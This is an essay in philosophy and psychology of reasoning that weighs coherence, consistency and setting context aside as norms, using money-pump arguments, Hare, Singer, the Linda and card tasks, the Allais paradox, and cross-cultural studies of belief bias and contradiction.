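*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who can have one of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries are close, the academic goes by prestige, and so prefers A to B and B to C. When they are far apart, the academic goes by money, and so prefers C to A. The dean, who has noticed this, offers to replace A with C for $20, then C with B for another $20, then B with A for another $20. The academic accepts each time and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer, and the dean can then start again.

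The example should worry anyone who thinks good judgment responds to the situation. Each preference is reasonable by itself, but together they form a circle because the academic relies on different considerations in different comparisons. A parent who puts family first in one comparison and independence first in the next could go wrong in the same way.

As it stands, the argument fails against an academic who knows the dean's whole plan. Someone who can see that the trades lead back to A will exchange A for C and stop. But Gustafsson describes a different sequence of offers that defeats foresight. The dean announces all of them in advance. First, the academic may pay $20 to keep A, which ends the meeting. If the academic declines, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and accepting also ends the meeting. If the academic declines again, the dean will offer C in exchange for A. The academic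 reasons backward from the end:

1. At the last offer, I would take C, because I prefer C to A.
2. So if I decline B, I will end up with C. I prefer B to C, so I would take B.
3. So if I decline to pay now, I will end up with B. I prefer A to B even after losing $20, so I should pay.

The academic pays $20 for a contract they could have had for free by declining all three offers. Resolving at the start to decline every offer would help, but keeping to that plan means turning down C at the last offer while still preferring it. Gustafsson argues that a choice should depend only on the options still open. If he is right, the academic chooses sensibly throughout, and the fault must lie in the preferences.

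### Incoherence that costs nothing

Few people ever meet someone who exploits their circular preferences. For *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) reviewed 107 articles and found no case of a person being repeatedly exploited in this way.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery ticket over another but put a higher price on the ticket they rejected. Suppose someone prefers ticket A but values it at $3 and ticket B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer with no ticket. Of the 1,036 articles their search found, only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In one of those experiments, a third of choices were reversals at first, but fewer than 5% were after nine rounds of such trading.

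Arkes and colleagues conclude that coherence cannot be a universal benchmark of rationality, and they would rather judge people by how accurate, healthy or successful they are. In their most forceful example, someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does is coherent. They cite an estimate that some 330,000 people died because the South African government held a similar belief and did not provide timely treatment. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it doesn't is incoherent, but would have provided the drugs.

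The example shows that coherence is nowhere near enough and that some incoherence is harmless, but incoherence may still be a fault. The second person's opinions add up to 100.9%, so a bookmaker could take less than a cent from her on a pair of one-dollar bets, and she could fix the problem by lowering 1% to 0.1%. She is the better judge because she is right about HIV. The trading experiments give some evidence that incoherence is a fault. People who lost money through their reversals mostly stopped making them, which suggests that they came to see them as mistakes. In ethics, it is also much harder to judge people's reasoning by its success instead of its coherence, because people who disagree about what Mary should do may also disagree about what would count as a good outcome.

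### Whether coherence gives reasons

In *Why be rational?*, Kolodny (2005) argues that people have no general reason to be coherent. One of his arguments concerns bootstrapping, in which a person creates a reason merely by having an attitude. The philosopher John Broome gives an example. Every statement implies itself, so if people ought to believe what their beliefs imply, they ought to believe whatever they already believe, however foolishly they came to believe it. Broome avoids this result by saying that people ought to avoid certain combinations of attitudes, which leaves them free to drop any attitude in the combination. Kolodny replies that some requirements of rationality do not have this form.

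He attributes the pressure to be coherent to what people believe about their reasons. Suppose someone believes both that Mary is to blame and that she isn't, and recognizes that the evidence points to blame. The evidence gives that person a reason to keep the first belief and drop the second. Doing so makes them consistent, but they didn't need consistency as an additional reason.

Daoust (2023) describes a reply by Alex Worsnip, who thinks coherence matters because it structures deliberation. On his view, people should treat incoherent combinations as off-limits before they weigh reasons. Someone judging Mary can then consider the evidence that she is to blame and the evidence that she isn't, but not the answer that she both is and isn't. This seems a fair description of how careful people think, though a critic could ask whether the combination is off-limits only because no evidence could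 support it. The question remains open, and Daoust (2020) reports that many philosophers, including Broome, are convinced that people ought to be consistent but cannot find a satisfactory argument for it.

Even if Kolodny is right, a person who accepts a contradiction is still making a mistake, as the error view claims, because she believes at least one thing that her evidence does not support. But a critic of dialectical reasoning then has to examine the evidence in each case, not just point out that an answer looks inconsistent.

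### Like cases

The demands discussed so far apply to any subject. R. M. Hare, the Oxford moral philosopher, argued that moral judgments are subject to a further one, which he called universalizability. People contradict themselves, he held, if they judge two situations differently while admitting that the situations share all their universal properties, meaning those one can describe without naming particular individuals. *Richard Hare*, an introduction to his work, gives the example of someone who thinks it wrong for you to break a promise to her but fine for her to break the same promise to you in exactly the same situation with the roles reversed. Hare's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

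1. To call an act wrong is to call it wrong because of features of the act and its situation.
2. Those features are universal. The mere fact that it was I who did it is not one of them.
3. So any act that shares all the features is wrong too.

This leaves room for context and family ties. Mary may put her own daughter first if she accepts that any mother in the same position may do so, because we can describe the relation between mother and daughter without naming anyone. Holistic reasoners are no less consistent than analytic ones for treating more circumstances as relevant.

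Peter Singer used this kind of consistency as a way to change people's minds. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. But many people in rich countries could save a distant stranger's life with a similarly small sacrifice, and they think doing so is optional. Singer argued that neither distance nor the presence of others who could help makes a moral difference. If he is right, and the cases don't differ in some other way that matters, people who would condemn him for walking past the child should also condemn themselves for not giving.

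Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a pattern they call moral consistency reasoning, in which someone notices that she judges two similar cases differently and looks for a morally relevant difference. If she finds none, she feels pressure to revise one of the judgments. For example, a person who is horrified by a dog in a tiny cage may start to wonder about pigs. She doesn't need a general principle first because she compares the cases directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* counts this among the more optimistic responses to evidence that fast, emotional thinking and slower, more deliberate thinking give people conflicting verdicts, since comparing cases may be a good way to deal with the conflict. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) uses the model to develop a method for ethics, partly because most philosophers who argue from cases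 don't explain how they resolve the inconsistencies they find.

Campbell and Kumar think consistency reasoning helps explain moral progress. It has plausibly changed individual minds, as Singer's argument evidently has. But nobody seems to have shown convincingly that it changed whole societies, which would require separating its effect from those of self-interest, new laws and personal contact.

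### What consistency cannot supply

No two real cases are alike in every respect, so applying the norm of consistency requires judging which differences matter. The child in the pond is nearby and may have only one possible rescuer, whereas the distant stranger has millions, and after one donation there will always be another stranger to save. If none of these differences is relevant, consistency requires the same verdict on both cases, but people have to decide on other grounds whether they are relevant. That requires looking closely at each situation, which is supposed to be the holistic reasoner's strength. Particularists would add that a feature may matter in one case but not in another.

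Consistency also doesn't determine which judgment to revise. A reader who accepts that Singer's cases are alike could conclude that he need not save the drowning child either. That conclusion would be monstrous, but it would remove the inconsistency just as well. Singer's argument works because readers are much surer that they must save the child than that they need not donate.

A cruel outlook can therefore meet all four demands. Hare discussed a fanatical Nazi who wants all Jews killed and who, on learning that he is Jewish, agrees that he and his family should die too. His beliefs can be consistent with one another even if many are false. His degrees of belief can follow the rules of probability and his preferences need not be circular, so neither need leave him open to exploitation. He also judges like cases alike, including his own.

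Hare first replied that most people who hold such views would abandon them if they sincerely imagined being the victim, so real fanatics are rare. He later argued that anyone who fully grasps what the victims want will come to want the same thing, just as strongly, for himself in their position. A fanatic's own wishes would then have to outweigh those of all his victims combined. But both replies depend on imagination and on giving other people's wishes equal weight, and someone can be consistent without either. Even the early version of the argument relied on more than universalizability. As LeMasters notes in *Hare on Universalizability*, Hare also required moral judgments to be prescriptive, so that someone who sincerely judges that an act ought to be done must be willing to have it done.

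Even a richer notion of coherence may not exclude the fanatic. Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue in *Coherence and Incoherence* that coherence has to do with whether attitudes support one another. Lack of conflict is not enough, in their view, because a random collection of unrelated attitudes may not conflict. That seems right, but the fanatic's beliefs about race may support his verdicts very well.

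### Compromise and the axiom

Nothing so far suggests that dialectical reasoners must be inconsistent. A critic might still suspect that people who compromise are inconsistent, because someone who gives a little to each of two principles seems to follow neither. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) formally tested whether compromise judgments are consistent.

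They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. If the country bombs civilians, the enemy will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and almost none will die if the country kills 4 million civilians. Between these extremes, about six fewer soldiers die for every four civilians killed. Most scenarios allowed intermediate choices like these, while earlier experiments on moral dilemmas mostly offered only the two extremes. Participants judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged them all again with one fact changed, either that the civilians had supported the war or that the soldiers had volunteered.

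Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether someone's choices could come from a single ranking of outcomes. If a person picks one outcome when she could have had another, she reveals that she ranks the first at least as high. She violates the axiom if her choices, taken together, also reveal that she ranks the second higher. For example:

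- In the version above, each million civilians spared costs 1.5 million soldiers. She spares no civilians and saves all 6 million soldiers. She could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4.5 million soldiers, so she must also rank her choice above sparing 1 million civilians and saving only 3.5 million soldiers.
- In another scenario, 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians are at risk, and each million civilians spared costs 3.5 million soldiers. Now she spares 1 million civilians and saves 3.5 million soldiers. She could have spared none and saved 7 million soldiers, so she must rank this choice above sparing none and saving 6 million.

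She has ranked the same two outcomes in opposite orders. She refused to protect civilians when few soldiers would die as a result, but protected them when many would.

Across the 21 scenarios, a person could commit up to 152 violations. Of the participants, 71% compromised at least once, and these participants chose a middle option more than half the time when one was available. The table gives the results for both real and simulated participants in the version in which neither group was willing.

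| Who made the choices | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulation: random choices | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulation: same average response to the numbers as participants, otherwise random | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulation: perfectly consistent apart from one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

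People who compromised were thus more consistent than simulated people who made a single mistake. They also adjusted to circumstances without losing consistency. When the description of the war changed, 78% of participants changed some judgments, and about half of these had no violations under either description. The changes mostly made moral sense. On average, participants gave civilians' lives the most weight when the soldiers had volunteered and the least when the civilians had supported the war.

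Guzmán and colleagues also think an unconscious system weighs the competing values and picks the best option, because nobody could deliberately keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. The psychologist Joshua Greene has explained moral dilemmas as a clash between an emotional alarm against doing harm and a calculation of lives saved. He responded to the experiment by saying that his theory allows for compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that no version of his theory explains why the compromises were consistent.

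That argument is weaker than the finding, because a very simple rule also satisfies the axiom. Suppose someone always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. In every scenario, this choice maximizes the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, and a person who always maximizes the same quantity cannot violate the axiom, except through rounding. She doesn't need an unconscious system or a record of her earlier answers. The average participant did not follow this rule, since participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But the rule shows that people can compromise deliberately and stay consistent with very little effort.

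It also shows that the axiom is easy to satisfy. Someone who always splits the difference satisfies it, and so does someone who gives civilians no weight and always bombs them all. So a critic who thinks a compromise is wrong has to object to how much weight it gives each side, since giving weight to both is not in itself inconsistent. The experiment covers only trade-offs that people can make by degrees, such as how many lives to risk on each side. Mary and her daughter could compromise in this way on how often they see each other, but it is less clear that they could do so on who decides whom the daughter marries.

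## Setting context aside as a norm of good reasoning

Requiring people to be consistent does not settle which differences between two cases matter. Defenders of the error view have another candidate norm that addresses this directly, which is that people should set aside what they happen to know, feel or owe and judge the problem as it stands. Many psychologists have treated the ability to do this as part of being rational. If they are right, people should learn to control the habit of considering the whole context.

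### What decontextualizing is

One argument from the psychology of reasoning is "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk." The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. A reader who decontextualizes sees that the argument has the same structure as "All A are B, C are A, so C are B", and judges both the same way. This suggests testing whether someone has decontextualized a problem by asking whether her answer would stay the same if the content changed but the structure did not.

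Setting context aside is different from impartiality, which concerns how much weight each person's interests get. A family judge who has heard twenty years of Mary's history can still be impartial, and the rule "mothers are always right" is partial even though it ignores everything about the particular mother. Setting context aside is also narrower than abstraction, since every description leaves out some detail and "family loyalty" is as abstract an idea as "contract".

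People can also decontextualize without ignoring facts. Suppose owners in a large survey favor one car and a friend passionately recommends another. A buyer who follows the survey sets aside a friendship and a vivid story, but she relies on more evidence than if she had followed her friend's advice.

In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes a more basic ability, cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from one's picture of the real world. A reader has to do this to suppose that all mammals walk. Decontextualizing requires decoupling, but people can also decouple while using context. For example, a daughter who imagines how Mary would take a letter is decoupling, and she draws on everything she knows about Mary.

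### The argument from ability

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West published an influential argument in 2000 that supports the norm. They were answering critics who thought that people who fail psychologists' reasoning tests may not be reasoning badly at all. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. On many classic tasks, most people depart from the answers that follow from logic, probability theory or decision theory.
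2. Random slips don't explain this. If they did, people who went wrong on one task would be no likelier to go wrong on another, but scores on different tasks correlate, typically at .25 to .40.
3. On many of the tasks, people with more cognitive ability come closer to the standard answer.
4. People who understand a problem better are more likely to accept the right norm for it, and abler people tend to understand problems better.
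5. So the pattern is evidence that the standard answers are right, and that the psychologists read the tasks correctly.

Stanovich and West usually measured ability by total scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test. Among about 180 students, the task most strongly correlated with ability (.47) was judging arguments like the one about whales, in which logic and belief conflict. In a second experiment with about 530 students, the correlation was .41.

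Another task describes Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Asked to rank several statements about her by probability, most people put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics reply that people reasonably take the shorter statement to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the error rate fell from 85% to 57%. So misreading probably explains some of the errors, but far from all.

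In a third task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Usually, fewer than 10% of people get this right. People do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and they have to decide whom to check.

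| Task | Students who gave the standard answer | Their average SAT score compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | 29 of 150 | 82 points higher |
| Cards, with a rule about destinations | 17 of 214 | 1,270 against 1,187 |
| Cards, with the drinking rule | 143 of 215 | 1,206 against 1,170 |
| Cards, with a rule about approving large sales | 127 of 214 | 1,198 against 1,189, not a reliable difference |

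Ability mattered most on the tasks whose correct interpretation critics dispute. Stanovich and West explain this by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking, which fills in context, from slower thinking, which can set it aside. Both lead to the same answer on the drinking-rule task, so it matters little which one a student relies on. They conflict on the Linda problem, where more able students more often override the first answer that comes to mind.

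If the critics' reading of the Linda problem were the more intelligent one, we would expect more able students to adopt it more often. They adopted it less often than other students, though most of them still gave the "wrong" answer. Among students in the top quarter for ability, 55.6% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, and 82.4% failed a harder kind of card task. The argument therefore rests on how answers shift as ability rises, not on what most able people think.

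Stanovich and West also don't recommend setting context aside everywhere. They think overriding the automatic answer is necessary in only a small minority of situations, though these are important in a technological society. In the interview, Stanovich stresses that the vast majority of what the automatic processes produce is rational. A norm with that many exceptions is too weak to establish the error view. Holistic reasoners would be wrong only where a task requires setting context aside, and someone would first have to show that moral questions are such tasks.

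### Understanding and acceptance

The fourth step of the argument comes from Paul Slovic and Tversky, who proposed in 1974 that the better people understand an axiom, the more readily they accept it. They tested this on a rule for setting things aside, the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some circumstances, people should ignore those circumstances when choosing between the options.

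The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people don't set context aside. In a hypothetical lottery, a person draws one of 100 tickets and has to choose first between options A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
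| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A because it makes them a millionaire for certain. They then choose D because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, and without those tickets A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Someone who follows Savage therefore has to choose A and C, or B and D.

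Slovic and Tversky gave participants arguments for both sides. The participants found Allais's case at least as convincing as Savage's and did not tend to change their choices to fit the axiom. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, ran a similar test with 147 people and real incentives, and the violations again persisted after an explanation of why the axiom is supposed to be rational. People do tend to see some other violations, including preferences that run in a circle, as mistakes once experimenters point them out, so stubbornness alone does not explain these results.

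By the standard of the fourth step, the sure-thing principle does badly. A defender of Allais can explain that someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 has thrown away a certain million and will regret it bitterly, whereas someone who picks D never had more than a small chance of winning. If the regret is part of the outcome, the other tickets matter. Broome warns that this kind of defense is too easy, because anyone who breaks an axiom can describe the outcomes in more detail until the violation disappears. He concludes that formal principles are not enough, and that we also need principles about which differences it is reasonable to care about. That seems logically right to me, and it makes it harder to treat setting context aside as a purely formal norm.

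### When abler people give the other answer

Stanovich and West found that their pattern fails on several tasks. Ability had no relation to how far students overestimated the number of people who share their opinions, and almost none to overconfidence about what they knew. On a few problems the pattern reversed. In one, students were told that AIDS occurs in one person in 1,000, and that a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. They had to estimate how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has AIDS.

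Among 1,000 people, the test will correctly pick out one and wrongly pick out about 50, so the probability is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Yet the students who answered over 90% had higher cognitive ability, on average, than those who answered under 10%. In a problem about a witness to a taxi accident, abler students also tended to go by how reliable the witness was and neglect how rare taxis of the reported color were.

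Stanovich and West treat such reversals as a warning that psychologists may have applied the wrong norm, or that participants may have understood the task differently. Their method has the merit that it can count against a standard answer as well as for one, but a reversal does not show which of the two has happened. For a randomly chosen person, the arithmetic leaves little doubt that 2% is correct. When Stanovich and West removed the phrase "false positive rate" from the problem, the pattern partly reversed, so the phrase may have misled people. Some students perhaps took it to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong, which would make 95% the right answer.

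The exception that matters most for ethics is probably myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favor of one's own side. Stanovich says in the interview that it is entirely uncorrelated with intelligence. Yet putting one's own side out of mind is close to what we ask of a fair judge. We have other reasons to be confident of that norm, so the lack of a correlation with intelligence does little to weaken it.

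### Ought from is, and the advantage of schooling

The psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans objected in 2011 that arguments of this kind derive an "ought" from an "is". The fact that abler people tend to give a certain answer implies that everyone ought to give it only if we assume that abler people's answers are right. That assumption is part of what needs to be shown in a dispute over norms. Stanovich and West had made much the same complaint about their own opponents, who took the average person's answer as a guide to the norm.

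This objection would be decisive against a proof, but Stanovich and West can say that they are only offering evidence. If the best mathematicians in a class agree on an answer, that is a reason to believe it, because we know from other problems that they are usually right. But we have no comparable record for disputed norms. Suppose students with high SAT scores sided with Phoebe's daughter more often than other students did. That could be because they understood the quarrel better, or because they were about to leave home for university themselves. Until we knew which, we could infer little from their scores about who was right.

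A related charge is that the tests reward schooling in one style of thought. Lockie (2015), in *Perspectivism, Deontologism and Epistemic Poverty*, discusses the best-known example, from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's work with illiterate Uzbek peasants in the 1930s. Luria told them that in the far north, where it snows, the bears are white, and that Nova Zemblya is in the far north and always snowy. He then asked what color the bears there are. The peasants typically replied that they had never been to the north, or asked why he was asking them when he had traveled and they had not.

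The peasants refused to answer the question from the premises alone, which doesn't show that they couldn't reason. Under Soviet rule, it may have been wise to say little to educated outsiders. Lockie argues that pupils in modern schools learn from early childhood to accept such questions, so a test that seems free of context is itself a context they know well. If so, SAT scores and success at decontextualizing correlate partly because both result from the same training. Stanovich and West themselves accept that their measures of ability don't apply outside the cultures that produced the tests.

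Lockie still thinks some answers are better than others. The premises did imply that the bears were white, and anyone who failed to draw that conclusion missed something. But he denies that the peasants were irrational, because he thinks people can be blamed only for failing to do what they were able to do. This distinction between missing a conclusion and being irrational seems sound. Learning a skill through schooling is also no objection to the skill, since people learn long division that way too.

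Stanovich and West add that modern life increasingly resembles the tests, and that scores on them predict success at work. That is a good reason to teach people to set context aside, but it depends on what people need to do, so it fits the complementarity view at least as well as the error view.

### Judging arguments in Seoul and Michigan

If holistic reasoners find it hard to set content aside, they should do worse when logic and belief conflict. Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (2002) with 99 students in Seoul and 87 European American students at the University of Michigan. Each student judged 16 arguments about familiar things, some valid and some invalid, with believable or unbelievable conclusions. Eight more arguments had the same structures but used letters and unfamiliar foreign words. The researchers told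 the students to suppose that the premises were true and to answer yes only if the conclusion followed.

| Type of argument | Koreans who answered yes | European Americans who answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 86.87% | 91.95% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 62.88% | 76.72% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 17.85% | 27.01% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 9.50% | 16.09% |

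Both groups showed belief bias, accepting believable conclusions more readily whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. With valid arguments, an unbelievable conclusion reduced acceptance by 24 percentage points among the Koreans and 15 among the Americans. The groups were about equally accurate on the abstract arguments, so Norenzayan and colleagues concluded that the Koreans and Americans did not differ in logical ability. The researchers thought the Koreans were less inclined to separate an argument's content from its structure.

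Unsworth and Medin, in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?*, reanalyzed the data in 2005 and drew a different conclusion. The Koreans answered yes less often to every type of argument. Someone who is reluctant to say yes will miss more valid arguments but also catch more invalid ones, just as a strict examiner fails more good candidates and more bad ones without being any worse at telling them apart. To measure accuracy, one has to count both kinds of success. With unbelievable conclusions, the figures are:

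- Koreans accepted 62.88% of valid arguments and rejected 90.51% of invalid ones, an average of 76.69%.
- European Americans accepted 76.72% of valid arguments and rejected 83.91% of invalid ones, an average of 80.32%.

The difference of under four points was not statistically significant. With believable conclusions, the Koreans were slightly ahead, at 84.51% against 82.47%. Unsworth and Medin concluded that there was no evidence of more belief bias among Koreans.

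That goes a little too far, because accuracy and belief bias are different things. A student who accepts anything believable will get more valid arguments right but more invalid ones wrong, so her average accuracy may barely change. A more direct measure is how much believability raised acceptance across valid and invalid arguments together. Calculated from the table, the increase was about 16 points for the Koreans and 13 for the Americans, still a small difference. A modest difference may be real, since the test of whether the gap in accuracy varied with the type of argument was right at the usual threshold of significance. But the 24 and 15 points that first suggested a cultural difference greatly overstate it.

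Even a larger difference may not have meant much. Someone who hears that whales walk because all mammals do should usually reject the conclusion and start doubting the premise, in line with Harman's account of reasoning. The students who rejected valid arguments made a mistake because they had been instructed to assume the premises were true, but people rarely argue about right and wrong under such instructions.

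### Leaving out too much

Besides using information that a task excludes, as in belief bias, people can ignore information that it requires. Psychologists call one such mistake the fundamental attribution error, which is attributing someone's behavior to their character when the situation explains it. In a classic experiment that Edward Jones and Victor Harris published in 1967, American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew that the writer couldn't choose a side tended to think that the writer of a pro-Castro essay really supported him.

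Norenzayan and colleagues report that East Asians are less prone to this error, and so conclude that neither style guarantees accuracy. The supporting studies vary in what they can show. In 1994, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared newspaper reports of two mass murders in the United States. They found that English-language reports dwelt more on the killers' characters, while Chinese-language reports dwelt more on their circumstances. But nobody understands the causes of the murders well enough to say which reporters were mistaken.

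A 1998 experiment by Incheol Choi and Nisbett is better evidence of error, because the researchers knew that the essay writers had no choice of side. At first, Koreans and Americans were about equally prone to mistake the assigned position for the writer's own view. After participants had written an essay on an assigned side themselves, the Koreans made this mistake less, while the Americans hardly changed. The Koreans were therefore not immune to the error, but they seem to have been quicker to use information about the situation once it was obvious. Other cultural differences have replicated unevenly, so even this one should be treated as a group tendency and not a fixed trait.

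Correcting for the situation can also take effort. In 1988 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a silent film of a woman who looked anxious, and told some of them that she was discussing embarrassing topics. Viewers who could give the film their full attention allowed for the topics, but those who had to memorize the list of topics while watching judged her to be an anxious person. The quick judgment left out the context and the careful one included it, which is the reverse of the Linda problem. Evans and Stanovich had evidently come to a similar view by 2013. Lockie notes that they wrote that year that decontextualization does not define the slower kind of thinking.

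The attribution error is also a problem for the argument from ability. In a 1977 experiment, one person made up quiz questions and another tried to answer them. People rated the questioner as more knowledgeable, overlooking the advantage of choosing the questions. Jack Block and David Funder later found that the more intelligent and socially competent participants were most susceptible to this error. Funder inferred that the supposed error comes from a generally useful way of judging people. Perhaps it does, but the judgment is still unfair to the contestant, who would have looked just as knowledgeable as the questioner if they had switched roles. If able people can leave out a circumstance that matters, we cannot use ability to decide which circumstances matter.

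### An aunt's two decisions

Suppose Ruth teaches history and has to mark her nephew's final exam. She is fond of him and knows he needs a good grade to get into university. She should set this aside and give his essay the mark she would give it if a stranger had written it. Many schools make this easier by replacing names with numbers, which is a simple form of decontextualization. If Ruth defended a higher mark by saying that a good aunt looks at the whole relationship, the other students could fairly complain that university places shouldn't depend on family ties.

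Even here Ruth should not set all context aside. If her nephew had a fever during the exam, the school might reasonably let him take it again, as it would any other student. The fever, unlike his relation to Ruth, affects how well the exam measured what he knows. The structure of the problem doesn't distinguish these two facts, so one has to know what exams are for to see which of them matters.

That night her nephew calls from a hospital. He has been in an accident, his parents are abroad, and he is frightened. Suppose Ruth reasons that several of her students are probably also in distress, that she can visit only one person, and that the fair thing is to draw lots. She has again treated him as she would a stranger, but this time she has missed what matters, which is that he called her because she is his aunt. Care ethicists, who put relationships at the center of morality, would say that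 being his aunt gives her a responsibility to him that she does not have to her students. One can agree that she should go to him without accepting their whole theory.

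## Contradictions and conflicts between duties

Ruth's evening could have been harder. Suppose she had already promised to spend it coaching Omar, a student with an exam the next morning. She ought to keep her promise and she ought to go to her nephew, and she can't do both. If she insists that both duties are real, a strict logician may accuse her of tolerating a contradiction. But people use that phrase for at least four different things:

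- Suspending judgment between rival claims. A juror who hears one witness say that the driver was drunk and another say that he was sober may wait for the blood test.
- Finding a sense in which each claim is true. Fraser (2012), in *Distinctions, judgment, and reasoning in classical Chinese thought*, gives an example from the Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who separated honor as moral standing from honor as social rank. A person can have one and lack the other.
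- Recognizing two duties that one cannot both fulfill, as Ruth does.
- Believing a statement and its denial, in the same sense and at the same time.

Only the last of these breaks the law of non-contradiction outright. The juror doesn't yet believe either witness, and Xunzi's person is honorable in one sense and not in another. Whether Ruth has contradicted herself depends on what else she believes about duties.

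Specialists sometimes blur these differences. In a UC Santa Barbara report on the survey of dialectical self-descriptions, Hamm quotes Spencer-Rodgers's example of someone who loves a partner who sometimes drives them crazy. Both feelings can be real at once, as Spencer-Rodgers says, but that is because they don't contradict each other.

### Proverbs, butterflies and falling weights

Peng and Nisbett began their experiments with proverbs, which coders classed as dialectical if they contained an apparent contradiction. About 12% of the proverbs in a Chinese collection were dialectical, compared with fewer than 3% in an American one. At the University of Michigan, 41 undergraduates from Taiwan and 70 white Americans rated how familiar each proverb was, how well they understood it, how much they liked it and how often they used it. Among proverbs from their own culture, the Chinese students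 preferred the dialectical ones and the Americans preferred the others. Familiarity might explain these preferences, so Peng and Nisbett ran a second test with Yiddish proverbs. The Chinese participants liked the dialectical ones more than the Americans did, and the groups did not differ on the rest.

One of their examples of a dialectical proverb is "Too humble is half proud", which they say explicitly contradicts the meaning of "humble". The proverb makes more sense as a shrewd remark about people who make a show of humility, and it would have no point if humility and pride were the same. Readers can also accept most of the other materials without accepting a contradiction.

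| What Peng and Nisbett presented | How a reader can accept all of it |
|---|---|
| "Too humble is half proud" | The humility is on display and the pride lies behind it |
| "Beware of your friends not your enemies" | Friends can do more harm because people trust them |
| A butterfly in Beijing affects the temperature around San Francisco, but a local butterfly does not | They are different butterflies |
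| One person sees a cup with a handle, and another sees a cup without one | They are looking from opposite sides |
| Mothers and daughters disagree about values | Each side may be right about some of the values |

The cup comes from an argument for the existence of God that Peng and Nisbett wrote in a dialectical style. The argument is that each person sees only part of the truth, so there must be a being above them all who sees the whole. This assumes that the partial views fit together. Their dialectical argument against Aristotle's claim that heavier objects fall faster is that wind and weather always affect how things fall.

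The logical alternative was Galileo's argument. If a heavy object is placed on top of a light one, the two together weigh more than the heavy one alone, so on Aristotle's assumption they should fall faster than it would. But the light one should also slow the heavy one down, so they should fall more slowly. The assumption leads to a contradiction and must be false. The argument about the weather also concludes that Aristotle's assumption must be false, so a student who prefers it rejects the assumption as firmly as Galileo did. The preference shows a taste for arguments about context, which is a mark of holistic reasoning, but it is little evidence of how the student handles contradiction.

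In the experiment with conflicting research findings, a student who gave both findings a middling rating may have been undecided. So none of the materials asked anyone to believe a statement and its denial. Peng and Nisbett make the bolder claim that in Chinese belief the law of non-contradiction applies only to concepts and abstractions, and can fail even there, because concepts reflect a reality full of contradictions. They draw this claim from scholarship on Chinese philosophy, and their experiments do not test it.

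### Believing, accepting and having a rule

Huss (2004), in *Cultural differences and the law of noncontradiction*, argues that the experiments don't show that any culture lacks the law, because they don't separate believing something from accepting it. If a culture did lack it, debate with other cultures would be very difficult. Huss points out that it is extremely hard to argue for the law without assuming it, so people who rejected it would be hard to persuade.

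Philosophers usually distinguish believing a claim, which is thinking it true, from accepting it, which is deciding to rely on it for some purpose. A defense lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Similarly, a student asked what Mary and her daughter should do may accept both women's complaints as a starting point for making peace without believing that both are true. A coder reading the answer can't tell whether the student believes both complaints or only accepts them.

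Engel (2007), in *Is There a Geography of Thought?*, finds a different ambiguity in the claim that Chinese people accept contradictions. It could mean that they hold contradictory beliefs, or that they have no rule against holding them. Either can be true without the other. The author in the preface paradox may have a strict rule against inconsistency and still hold inconsistent beliefs, while someone else may be fond of paradoxical sayings but never believe that her front door is both locked and unlocked.

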